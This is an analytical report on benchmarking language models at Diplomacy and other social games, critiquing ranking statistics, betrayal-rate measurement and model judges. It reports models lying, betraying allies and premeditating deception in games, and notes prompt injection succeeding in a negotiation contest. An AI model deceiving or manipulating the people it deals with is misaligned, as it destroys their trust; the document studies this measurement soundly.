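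In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead, although England had agreed to nothing. A person would have asked what Russia meant, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. It had learned to treat such thanks as a sign of an agreement, because in human games they usually follow a real one.

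In full-press play, imitators make moves somewhat like those of humans, but they don't judge other players' messages as humans would. A tournament that used them to measure persuasion would mostly reward sending many messages. Today's chat models are far more capable than these imitators, but they also learned from human text, so it would be worth checking whether sending more messages also raises a model's score in games with them.

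### Human-written programs as fixed points

A yardstick doesn't have to be a person. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, gives language models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, and then enters those programs in a tournament with nine strong programs that people wrote and three simple demonstration programs. All entrants receive an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a program with rating R, the expected win rate against a reference program with rating Rᵢ is

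1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400)).

McPheeters averages this over the twelve reference programs and rescales it so that the weakest demonstration program, Four Gate Dragoon, gets 0 and the best human-written one, Stardust, gets 100. A model with a score of 50 is halfway between them in expected win rate. When stronger models arrive next year, they can still be compared with Stardust.

The scale measures models against programs written by people, however, and a person playing StarCraft might beat Stardust or lose to it. The reference programs also account for less of the evidence than the formula suggests. Each model-written program plays 366 games, and 294 of them (80%) are against other model-written programs but still affect R. This does little harm if players can be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest, but DORA and SearchBot could not be ranked this way. A Diplomacy version should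 count only the games against the reference programs.

It would also need reference programs that can negotiate. The older hand-written Diplomacy agents exchanged fixed proposals, such as an offer of alliance, and could not read messages in ordinary language. They could anchor a no-press scale, but in full press the closest to a fixed reference is Cicero, which has a known score among human players and whose code Meta has published. Guan and colleagues used it as a reference for Richelieu.

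### Recorded positions and human labels

Past human games can supply a baseline. Li, Ng and colleagues used them to compare negotiation messages. Bakhtin and colleagues used about 630 games held out of training to compare moves, and found that DORA's choices drifted further from human ones the longer it trained, a sign of trouble that its self-play scores could not show.

The comparison shows how closely a choice resembles a human's, not how good it is, and it stops after one turn. Full-press records are also hard to get. Meta obtained nearly 13 million messages from webDiplomacy for Cicero but did not release them, to protect the players' privacy. Other researchers have built a smaller set of annotated dialogues for work on detecting lies. If the records are public, the language model may also have been trained on the game.

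Human labellers can replace the judgement that human players provide, and this works just as well on games between models. Experts read messages that Cicero wrote in 126 situations. They marked whether each message fitted the position and Cicero's plan, and whether it was clearly better than an average person's message. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as clearly better, compared with 21% for a plain language model without information about the board or the plan.

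Human judges disagree as well. In the blind review of the no-press games, all three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They had each read a different set of seven games, so the agent may have played well in one set and badly in the other. Several judges have to read the same games to find out how much of a disagreement comes from the judges.

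The same goes for model judges. Duffy and colleagues checked theirs by running GPT-4o three times on 50 messages, with different amounts of randomness, and found 84% agreement, so the labels are fairly repeatable. But if GPT-4o consistently labels a vague courtesy as a promise, all three runs will make the same mistake, and only a human reader would catch it. A person could label 50 messages in perhaps an hour or two, which makes this the quickest calibration available.

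### People who write the prompts

In a contest like Every's Battle of the Bots, contestants bring human ideas about strategy into the game through the prompts they write. Duffy and colleagues cut Mistral-Small's hold orders from 59% to 24% just by changing the wording of its prompt, so seven prompts from seven people should produce more varied opponents than seven copies of one default prompt.

The negotiation competition worked in the same way. MIT Sloan describes one entry, an agent called "Therapist 2.0", whose creator told it to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it had learned from listening to get the most out of the deal. A standard prompt is unlikely to include that plan, but a person might well try it in a Diplomacy game.

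During play, however, the model still decides whether to believe a letter, so human-written prompts do not replace human opponents. They may even make play less like play between humans, because contestants competing for prize money will look for whatever works on models. In the negotiation competition, successful tactics included prompt injection.

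## Claims that one model plays better than another

The claim that o3 plays Diplomacy better than Kimi-K2 could mean that o3 won a particular game, ranks higher among language models, or is a strong player by human standards, and each meaning requires different evidence.

The record of a game is enough to show that one model beat another in that game. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which o3 played Russia and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played Turkey. Late in 1903 o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centres, in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could still have defended itself, and by the autumn of 1905 Russia had taken Turkey's last centre. This win doesn't show that o3 plays better, because Russia starts with one more unit than Turkey, five other players were also making choices, and the next game might have gone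 the other way.

Researchers who rank o3 above Kimi-K2 have to say which models they are ranking, give them equal conditions, and run enough games that luck is unlikely to decide the order. To call o3 strong by human standards, they also have to compare it with human players, because the best model could still be no better than a mediocre club player.

### The scores in the France test

The most careful published ranking comes from the France test, in which each model played 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. Kimi-K2 and o3 never played each other in it, so the ranking compares how well each did against the same weak opponents.

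The game score combines survival, supply centres and a bonus for an early win, so a model's average score does not show how often it won. A model that won ten games in 1920 with 18 centres (48 points each) and survived ten others with nine centres (34 each) would average 41 points. A model that survived 20 games with 16 centres, without winning any, would have the same average.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Duffy and colleagues printed a table of twelve models, with each model's score and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They left the table out of the 2026 conference version.

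| Model | Game score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
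| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The scores understate the differences between models, because a model that survives to 1925 gets 25 points for that alone. If Gemma survived every game, its score of 29.4 means that it finished with 4.4 centres on average, little more than the three France starts with. Subtracting 25 from o3's score leaves 16.2, nearly four times as much. Duffy and colleagues remark that the models differ less here than on ordinary language tests. The points for survival seem a simpler explanation for this than their suggestion that strategic reasoning may level off at fairly small model sizes.

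The ± figures are most likely 95% margins of error, because reading them that way reproduces a significance test that the paper reports for o3 and Kimi-K2. To compare two models, their margins have to be combined:

margin for the gap = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

For o3 and Kimi-K2 this gives √(3.1² + 3.7²) = 4.8 points, and the gap between them is only 0.6. The same is true of the rest of the top six. Even o3's lead of 3.1 points over Llama 3.3 70B is smaller than its margin of 4.0, so the test is not good evidence that o3 is the best of the six.

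All six are well ahead of the bottom five, from Command A down, and Qwen3-235B falls in between. Gemma is last by more than the error, but the order of the other four at the bottom could easily change if they played another 20 games.

Of the 66 pairs, 44 differ by more than their margin, though a few only barely do. For example, Llama 4 Maverick leads Qwen3-235B by 3.6 points with a margin of 3.5. With 66 comparisons, about three would exceed their margin by luck even if all the models were equally good, so the narrow cases are weak evidence that one model plays better.

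Duffy and colleagues point out that more games would help, but telling closely matched models apart takes a great many. Reducing the margin of error to the size of the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2 would take roughly 1,100 games for each model. At the paper's price of $250 for 20 games, o3's games alone would cost about $14,000.

A model can also score higher without better strategy if it writes fewer invalid orders or gets a better prompt. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Most models made more of these errors as they gained units, but o3 made hardly any more, so part of its advantage may be that it can still write correct orders for a large army. New prompt wording alone raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine.

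The table also has no row for Devstral-Small as France. That row would show how much of a score comes from the seat, because all seven players would be the same model. The closest substitute is Mistral-Small, which is the same size and comes from the same company. Its score of 31.1 corresponds to about six centres if it always survived. That is slightly more than the 4.9 each power would hold if seven players divided the board equally, which may only mean that France is a good seat against these opponents.

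### Whether larger models play better

Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better and that strategic ability grows with model size. Four of the twelve models can't be used to check this, because OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The other eight models fit the claim rather well. From largest to smallest, they are Kimi-K2 (about a trillion parameters), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion), Qwen3-235B, Command A (111 billion), Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small (24 billion) and Gemma 3 12B. Their scores fall in the same order except for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 5.3 points more than Command A, well outside the 2.8-point margin of error. It also scored 2.7 points more than Qwen3-235B, which is over three times its size, though that gap is within the margin of error.

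The paper's own size groups fit the results less well. It lists Llama 3.3 70B as small, but that model clearly beat two listed as medium, Command A and GPT-4.1 nano. The paper also lists Kimi-K2 as medium, although it is the largest of the eight models with a published size.

Size can also mean the number of parameters a model uses to produce each word. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion, and Kimi-K2, which uses 32 billion. Command A and Llama 3.3 70B use all of theirs. By this measure, Command A is the largest of the eight models, Maverick is one of the smallest, and most of the pattern disappears.

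Models with a larger total size probably tend to play better in this test. But the companies that build the largest models also tend to spend the most on training them, and eight models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of spending. Size also poorly predicts which of two particular models will play better.

### The link to Chatbot Arena

No humans play in the games behind these scores, but Duffy and colleagues compare the scores with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena site put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.651 between the ratings and the game scores, and take it as a sign that the test ranks models sensibly. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise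 together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

With only twelve models, the correlation is very uncertain. The usual way to find its 95% interval is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly the same everywhere, add and subtract the margin, and convert the results back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.651) / (1 − 0.651)) = 0.777

standard error = 1 / √(12 − 3) = 0.333

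interval for z = 0.777 ± 1.96 × 0.333 = 0.124 to 1.430

interval for the correlation = 0.12 to 0.89

So the true relation could be very weak or very strong. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the twelve models as independent, although several are related models from the same company.

The correlation also depends heavily on a few models. Removing o3 lowers it to 0.56, with an interval that includes zero, while removing only the two Llama models raises it to 0.92. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but came sixth at Diplomacy, while Mistral-Small has a higher rating than either Llama and came second to last. There is no good reason to drop any of these models, but a correlation that changes this much when one or two are removed is weak support for the ranking.

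The link to people is also indirect. Arena voters judge answers to everyday questions, and a model can answer those well but play Diplomacy badly. The correlation may mean only that generally capable models do better at most things, including this test. Even a perfect correlation would only concern the order of the models, and it would be the same whether all twelve were weaker or stronger than an average human player.

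Having people play France against the same six copies of Devstral-Small would be a more direct check. Each game would need one person instead of the six who played with Cicero. A game to 1925 has 50 movement turns, so at ten minutes a turn, 20 games would take about 170 hours of human time. The result would show whether o3's 41.2 is a good score for a person in that seat, but not how o3 would do against people.

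### o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages

o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score, but the other powers rated their relationship with o3 much more warmly, even though o3 usually built up a large military. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these good relationships held o3 back, since a model may be less likely to take territory from its allies. To find out, they ran the same test in no-press mode.

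In games without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, with a p-value of 0.021. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 2% of the time. In full press, the gap was 0.65 points, with a p-value of 0.79. Duffy and colleagues interpret the difference between the two settings as o3 playing better once it was free of its negotiated obligations.

The two p-values can't support that conclusion. Each of them compares one gap with zero, but the claim is that the gap was larger without messages than with them. To test it, the two gaps have to be compared with each other:

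1. The difference between the gaps is 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points.
2. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.34 points for the no-press gap and 2.44 for the full-press gap.
3. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(1.34² + 2.44²), or about 2.8 points.
4. A difference of 2.45 is less than one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.38.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +8 points, so o3's lead may well have been larger without messages, but it could also have been the same or somewhat smaller.

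The two results look so different largely because full-press scores vary more from game to game. Even if o3 had also led by 3.1 points in full press, the p-value there would have been about 0.20. The lead would have been statistically significant only in the other mode, even though the messages had made no difference to its size.

There is still reasonable evidence that o3 plays better than Kimi-K2 as France in no-press games against Devstral-Small. The idea about alliances is also worth testing properly, particularly since o1 finished with fewer centres in SPIN-Bench when players could negotiate. Researchers would need around 200 games per model in each mode to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.5 points.

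### What fifteen mixed games can rank

One advantage of Every's public games over the France test is that the strong models played each other. But if there were only 15 games, each model played about six.

Here is an illustration of how little six games can show. The numbers are invented and are not Every's results. Suppose that all 18 models are equally good, that each plays six games, and that every game has one outright winner. Each model then has a one-in-seven chance of winning any game it plays. The probability that a particular model wins at least three of its six is

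1 − (6/7)⁶ − 6 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁵ − 15 × (1/7)² × (6/7)⁴ ≈ 0.04

A model that won half its games would look like a champion, and a 4% chance might seem small enough to rule out luck. But there are 18 models, and any of them could be the lucky one. If their records were independent, the probability that at least one would win three or more games is

1 − (1 − 0.042)¹⁸ ≈ 0.53

They are not quite independent, because only one player can win each game, but the answer would still be close to a half. Such a "champion" could easily appear in a field of identical players.

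Six games can also be too few to show that a model is better. A model with twice the normal chance of winning would win at least three of the six only about 23% of the time, and about 13% of the time it would win none. In real games, differences between the seven powers would make the results even harder to interpret, since a model could easily draw weak starting positions in most of its games.

A ranking would become more reliable fairly quickly with more games. In 36 games, each model would get about 14 seats. Seven wins in 14 would be much harder to explain by luck, since the chance that any of 18 equally strong models would win that many is about 3%. Fifteen games are too few to rank the models, though a report can still list who won each game.

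Researchers can also use a rating method designed for games with many players. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 games among 49 models in a contest of cooperation, conflict and persuasion that only one player can win. He rated them with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player i a skill θᵢ and sets its chance of finishing first at

exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ), summed over all players in the game.

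Seven equally skilled players would each have a one-in-seven chance of winning. The method gives more credit for a win over strong opponents, and Murphy's version also estimates how uncertain each skill is. In *Agent Island*, GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 second with 3.10. If these skills are on the scale in the formula, GPT-5.5 would win about two-thirds of its games against six opponents as good as GPT-5.2. A Diplomacy tournament could use the same method, with an extra term for each power because some starting positions are harder than others.

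Even a precise rating only covers the models that took part. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks models at the hidden-role game Werewolf, with GPT-5 in first place. Foaster chose models that already played reasonably well, and warns that the one in last place is therefore not necessarily bad.

### The same leader in other games

If one model leads in several different games, its rank is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one game. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case. It was far ahead on the Diplomacy chart that sensho posted in September 2026. That lead is weak evidence by itself, but in November the model also came first in Clocktower Bench, which Patel built around the party game Blood on the Clocktower (*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, 2026).

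In that game, a small evil team hides among a larger good team. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. Every day the players discuss what they know and vote on whom to execute. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. Most players have a special power, such as learning who might be evil, so the evil team has to invent false information that fits everything the others find out.

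Patel ran 386 games, with copies of one model as the whole good team and copies of another as the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. With that gap, Astra should win about 92% of games between the two by the Elo formula, though the percentage depends on the rating method as well as on direct results. Even if the field had only ten models, there would be 45 pairs, with an average of fewer than nine games each. But the gap is so large that Astra's lead is probably real.

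Patel illustrates the play behind this rating with a game in which Astra's evil team faced Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to have the power to identify suspects, and a teammate whose power still worked after death offered to be accused. The good team executed the teammate, and another good player confirmed that the executed player had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player at the table, and the evil team won.

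Lying may not explain Astra's overall lead, however. According to Blanco's second-hand account, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost equally well on the evil team, and OpenAI's advantage came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. A single rating can therefore combine different skills, as a Diplomacy score combines tactics and negotiation.

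Astra's teammates were always other copies of Astra, which probably interpret a hint or a half-finished plan in the same way. One version of DORA did badly among copies of its equally skilled twin, so this shared understanding may not extend to unfamiliar players. Clocktower Bench measures how well a team of Astras plays against a team of another model. A single Astra among six different players, as in Diplomacy, could do better or worse.

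Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking of the same game, has different models at the top. Kimi K2.6 has a rating of 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1743 ± 101 after 26. With margins that wide, the four-point gap is too small to show which model plays better. Kimi K2.6 won about three-quarters of its games on either side, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as the good team and 58% as the evil one.

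Astra's general ability is a likely reason for its success across games. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so the order depends on the task. Among earlier models, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* ranks Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top in chess. Gemini 3 Pro also leads CodeSOTA's Diplomacy list, though GPT-5.5, a later model, led in Agent Island.

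Results like these make it somewhat more believable that a model which wins at Diplomacy against other models is good at such games in general. They are much weaker evidence that it would beat people, because the opponents in each of these social games were models. All the rankings could therefore be biased in the same way, for example if the opponents were too trusting.

A model that beats other models can still be far weaker than the best programs written by people, as results from StarCraft show. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports the October 2026 edition of the contest in which models write programs to play the game. GPT-6 Astra again came clearly first among the models, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. That is a deficit of about 450 Elo points, slightly more than Astra's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in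 Clocktower Bench.

The one-hour limit puts the models at a disadvantage, and winning at StarCraft takes no negotiation, so Astra might do far better against people at Diplomacy. But StarSkirmish can show how far the models are from programs written by people because its field includes such programs, and the Diplomacy rankings have no comparable reference point.

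## Claims that a model betrays often

Betrayals are harder to count than supply centres because they depend on what a player promised and what it meant to do, and the order record contains neither. Claims that a model often betrays other players are usually based on comparing its messages with its orders. This can show that the model didn't do what it said it would do, but it usually can't show why. Most people who hear the word "betrayal" assume that the model broke its promise deliberately.

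### Four explanations for one order

Here, a broken promise is any promise that the player's orders did not carry out, whatever the reason. A lie is a promise that a player makes without intending to keep it. A player changes its mind if it meant the promise but later decides against it. A failed order is one that the player tried to give but got wrong. Betrayal means knowingly breaking a promise that another player still relies on. The betrayal rate counts all broken promises, not just betrayals.

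In the attack on Rumania, Austria promised to support the Russian fleet, and the record shows that its army in Budapest held. Any of these could be the explanation:

| | When Austria promised | When Austria wrote its orders | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | It already planned to leave Russia without support | It ordered the army to hold | A Budapest holds |
| Change of mind | It meant to help | Turkey had just offered it Greece, so it ordered the army to hold | A Budapest holds |
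| Broken promise without deceit | It meant to help | It had left the promise out of its diary summary, and ordered the army to hold | A Budapest holds |
| Failed order | It meant to help | It ordered support for an army in Sevastopol, but the unit there is a fleet, so the harness made its own army hold | A Budapest holds |

A lie can also look like a kept promise in the record. This would happen if Austria promised Russia support without meaning to give it, then decided it needed Russia and gave the support.

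*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the study of people playing with Cicero, separates lies from broken commitments in a similar way, but treats silent changes of mind more strictly. In its example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark instead to defend against France and doesn't tell England. The study counts this as deception even if Germany was sincere at first, because England may have planned its own moves around the agreement. It also notes that an excuse such as "sorry, I typed the order wrong" may itself be a lie.

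### How Duffy and colleagues count broken promises

The best-documented betrayal rates for games between language models come from Duffy and colleagues. They tracked four models that played France: Kimi-K2, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small, with eight games for each. GPT-4o served as the model judge, in two separate roles:

1. The first judge reads France's messages and marks any promises. It sorts them into defence (such as a non-aggression pact), offence (a joint attack), neutrality (staying out of a conflict) and support (backing another power's unit).
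2. If it finds several possible promises, the researchers keep the one it is most confident about.
3. The second judge compares that promise with France's next set of orders and marks it as kept or broken. Attacking a partner breaks a promise, and so does helping someone else attack it or failing to do what France had promised.

The betrayal rate is the share of these promises that the second judge marks as broken. The mean rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

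The first judge's instructions define a promise broadly, counting "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. Suppose France writes to Italy, "Let's take Munich this autumn", but stays where it is because Italy refuses. The judge could record a broken promise, although France had only made a suggestion.

Recording only one promise at a time also hides double-dealing. France might promise England help against Germany and promise Germany help against England, then keep one of the promises. If the judge was more confident about the promise France kept, France is recorded as having kept its word.

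Checking promises against only the next set of orders also affects the count of betrayals, as one of the paper's own case studies shows. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back its armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied fully, but France invaded three turns later, in spring 1908. Duffy and colleagues present this as a betrayal, but their promise tracking would check the 1906 offer only against the orders for autumn 1906. The invasion would count as a broken promise only if France had made Italy a new promise that spring.

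The second judge also labels each broken promise with a reason: pressure, opportunism, a long-term strategy or "chaotic" play. None of these labels covers a player that tried to keep its word but wrote the order incorrectly.

### Why models broke promises of support most often

The rate of broken promises varies much more by type of promise than by model. For each model, the table gives the share of each type that it broke, with that type's share of all the model's promises in brackets. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small can be calculated from the other columns.

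| | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | 51.2% |

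Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of a promise's strategic drawbacks, because they keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order for one particular unit. A player that chose legal orders at random would understand nothing about strategy but would probably show much the same pattern.

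Mistakes push the rates in the same direction, because a unit with an invalid order holds. A failed order can only help France keep a promise to stay out of Italy, but it breaks a promise to support an Italian attack. Orders to support another power are also harder to get right than most, because the harness doesn't list them.

Invalid orders made up at most 14% of any model's total, too few to explain why models broke about 70% of their support promises. But according to the paper's appendix, only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded, and the rate varied by model. Some failed because an enemy attacked the supporting unit, and others were legal but had no effect, for instance because they didn't match the move they were meant to support.

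Qwen3 kept 25.6% of its support promises. If half of the promised supports it attempted failed, and the judge counted every failure as a broken promise, Qwen3 would have attempted 51.2% of them. Failed orders would then account for about a third of its broken promises. It would never have attempted the rest, though it may have forgotten some of them.

The defence and neutrality columns are therefore better evidence of betrayal. Breaking a promise not to attack usually takes a deliberate move, although the defence column also includes some promises to protect another power. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defensive promises and Gemini 18.9%. If the judge kept one promise per turn, eight games to 1925 contain at most 400 promises per model, and 50 to 60 of those would be defensive. A 30-point gap in samples of that size is unlikely to be luck, although promises from the same game are not fully independent.

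The overall rates are harder to compare because the models made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's were offers of joint attacks, which every model broke often. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, and broken each type as often as it actually did, its overall rate would have been 54.7%, higher than Kimi-K2's 51.2%. But if Kimi-K2 had made Mistral-Small's mix, its rate would have been 51.7%, compared with Mistral-Small's 46%. So which of the two is less reliable depends on the mix of promises. Mistral-Small's high rate for joint attacks is uncertain because it offered very few, perhaps 20.

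### How much the judge's mistakes could matter

Along with the 84% agreement between GPT-4o's three runs on 50 messages, Duffy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.5. Kappa is a measure of how far judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.5 imply that 68% agreement would be expected by chance. Two raters labeling messages at random would agree that often if each gave the same label to 80% of them, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Much of the 84% may therefore be due to one label being very common. The check was on messages, so it seems to cover only the first judge's task of finding promises. Duffy and colleagues report no separate check on whether the second judge could tell kept promises from broken ones.

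Li and colleagues compared several model judges with three human experts, who labelled 128 messages from human games for tactics such as apologies and reasoning. Agreement was moderate on average and depended heavily on the prompt. Written instructions improved it, and examples helped even more. Paid crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the models did. Promises may be easier or harder to spot than apologies, so these results don't transfer to GPT-4o's labels.

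To see what errors would do to the betrayal rates, suppose that the second judge wrongly marks a share *a* of kept promises as broken, and a share *b* of broken promises as kept. If the true betrayal rate is *p*, the measured rate is

r = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model and it does better than guessing, its errors don't change the order of the models. Two judges that err independently would agree about 84% of the time if each had a 9% rate for both kinds of error. At that rate, Gemini's measured 35.2% would correspond to a true rate of 32%, and Kimi-K2's 51.2% to about 51.5%, so the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

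The order can change only if the errors differ between models. They quite possibly do, since Kimi-K2 proposed many joint attacks, which a judge could mistake for promises, while Gemini mostly promised to stay out of the way. Suppose that the judge marks a share *e* of Kimi-K2's kept promises as broken, overlooks the same share of Gemini's broken ones, and makes no other mistakes. The true rates would be

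Kimi-K2: (51.2% − e) / (1 − e)

Gemini: 35.2% / (1 − e)

The two models' true rates are equal, at 41.9%, when *e* is 16%. With larger errors, Gemini would break more promises than the other model. The order would reverse at about 7% for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, and at 5% for Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small.

Kimi-K2 probably did break more of its recorded promises than Gemini, because errors of 16%, all in the least helpful direction, are unlikely. The order of the other models is much less certain. Errors of that size are still possible. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* used a trained language parser to find broken commitments, and in a check on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real. It also missed 29% of the real ones.

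### The models in the best-known claims

The most famous betrayal claims are about o3 and Claude. In a Product Hunt launch post, Every called o3 a "master manipulator" that lied and backstabbed its way to victory, and wrote that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", even when losing. Every made a broader claim in the subtitle of *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), that the most successful models learned to lie and betray.

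Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, none of which was o3 or a Claude model. The published rates therefore neither support nor contradict what Every wrote about o3 and Claude. The September 2026 chart that put Claude models highest for betrayal isn't usable evidence either, because nobody knows how its maker counted betrayals.

The gap for o3 would be fairly easy to fill, because o3 played 20 games in the France test and the same two judges could read its messages from those games. The claim that Claude never betrays is harder to establish. Even if Claude had made 30 promises and kept them all, its true betrayal rate could still be as high as about 10%, since a player with that rate would keep 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

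### Asking for the plan before the promise

Researchers can learn something about intent without human judges if they ask a model for its plan before it makes a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, did this in a study that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used six simple games instead of Diplomacy. Five players took part in each game, and each round had three stages:

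1. Each player privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will tell the others.
2. The players announce their intended actions one after another. Nothing binds them to these announcements.
3. Each player sees all the announcements and chooses its real action.

The players then rate how much they trust one another, and these ratings go into the next round's planning. A game lasts ten rounds.

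In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if all five order the cheap dish and $2 if all five order the expensive one. But a diner who orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one gains $6.80, so everyone has a reason to say they will order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

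Shi and colleagues call it premeditated deception when a player plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one. This corresponds to a lie in the Austrian example. They call it an impulsive deviation when the plan and the announcement match but the final choice differs, which corresponds to a change of mind. Failed orders are rare because the player only has to name one of a few valid actions, and nobody has to interpret a vague letter.

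The table gives the share of announcements that each model broke when all five players were copies of it. The figure in brackets is the share that it broke with premeditation. Each cell covers 1,000 announcements.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (96.6%) | 26.7% (26.2%) | 98.4% (98.2%) |
| El Farol Bar (go out only if few others do) | 49.3% (15.9%) | 36.6% (27.0%) | 98.6% (98.6%) |
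| Tragedy of the Commons (share a lake's fish) | 74.2% (40.2%) | 53.8% (48.0%) | 10.1% (2.8%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must give up a reward) | 29.2% (1.3%) | 61.9% (27.5%) | 65.7% (57.2%) |
| Public Goods (pay into a common pool) | 25.5% (23.5%) | 19.8% (18.2%) | 87.6% (82.9%) |
| Weakest Link (match the lowest effort) | 15.3% (11.6%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 25.0% (18.8%) |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a model's rate of deception is not fixed. Claude was the model that kept its word most often in four of the six games, but Llama was in the fishing game and GPT-5.2 was in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A model's rate of betrayal in a single game therefore can't show whether it has a stable tendency to betray.

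The private plans also make it possible to tell lies from changes of mind, which a betrayal rate counts together. GPT-5.2 broke nearly half of its announcements in the El Farol game, and about two-thirds of those breaks were changes of mind. In the Diner's Dilemma it broke nearly all of its announcements, and almost all of those breaks were lies.

A lie isn't always a betrayal in the usual sense. GPT-5.2 and Llama lied at almost the same rate in the Diner's Dilemma, but GPT-5.2 kept ordering the expensive dish, while Llama mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Llama's lies left the whole group better off, with an average gain of $2.99 each, compared with $2.00 for GPT-5.2's.

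Claude's rate in the same game fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second. It kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped pretending that it wouldn't. Claude would have looked completely dishonest in a one-round study, but might have looked fairly honest over a hundred rounds.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan is only more text from the model and may not reflect whatever actually produces the choice. The prompt also asks separately what the player will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. The model sees its plan again before the final choice, and this may make it more likely to carry the plan out. In games with more than two actions, a player can choose something that matches neither its plan nor its announcement. The paper's text excludes these cases from premeditated deception, but its formula includes them.

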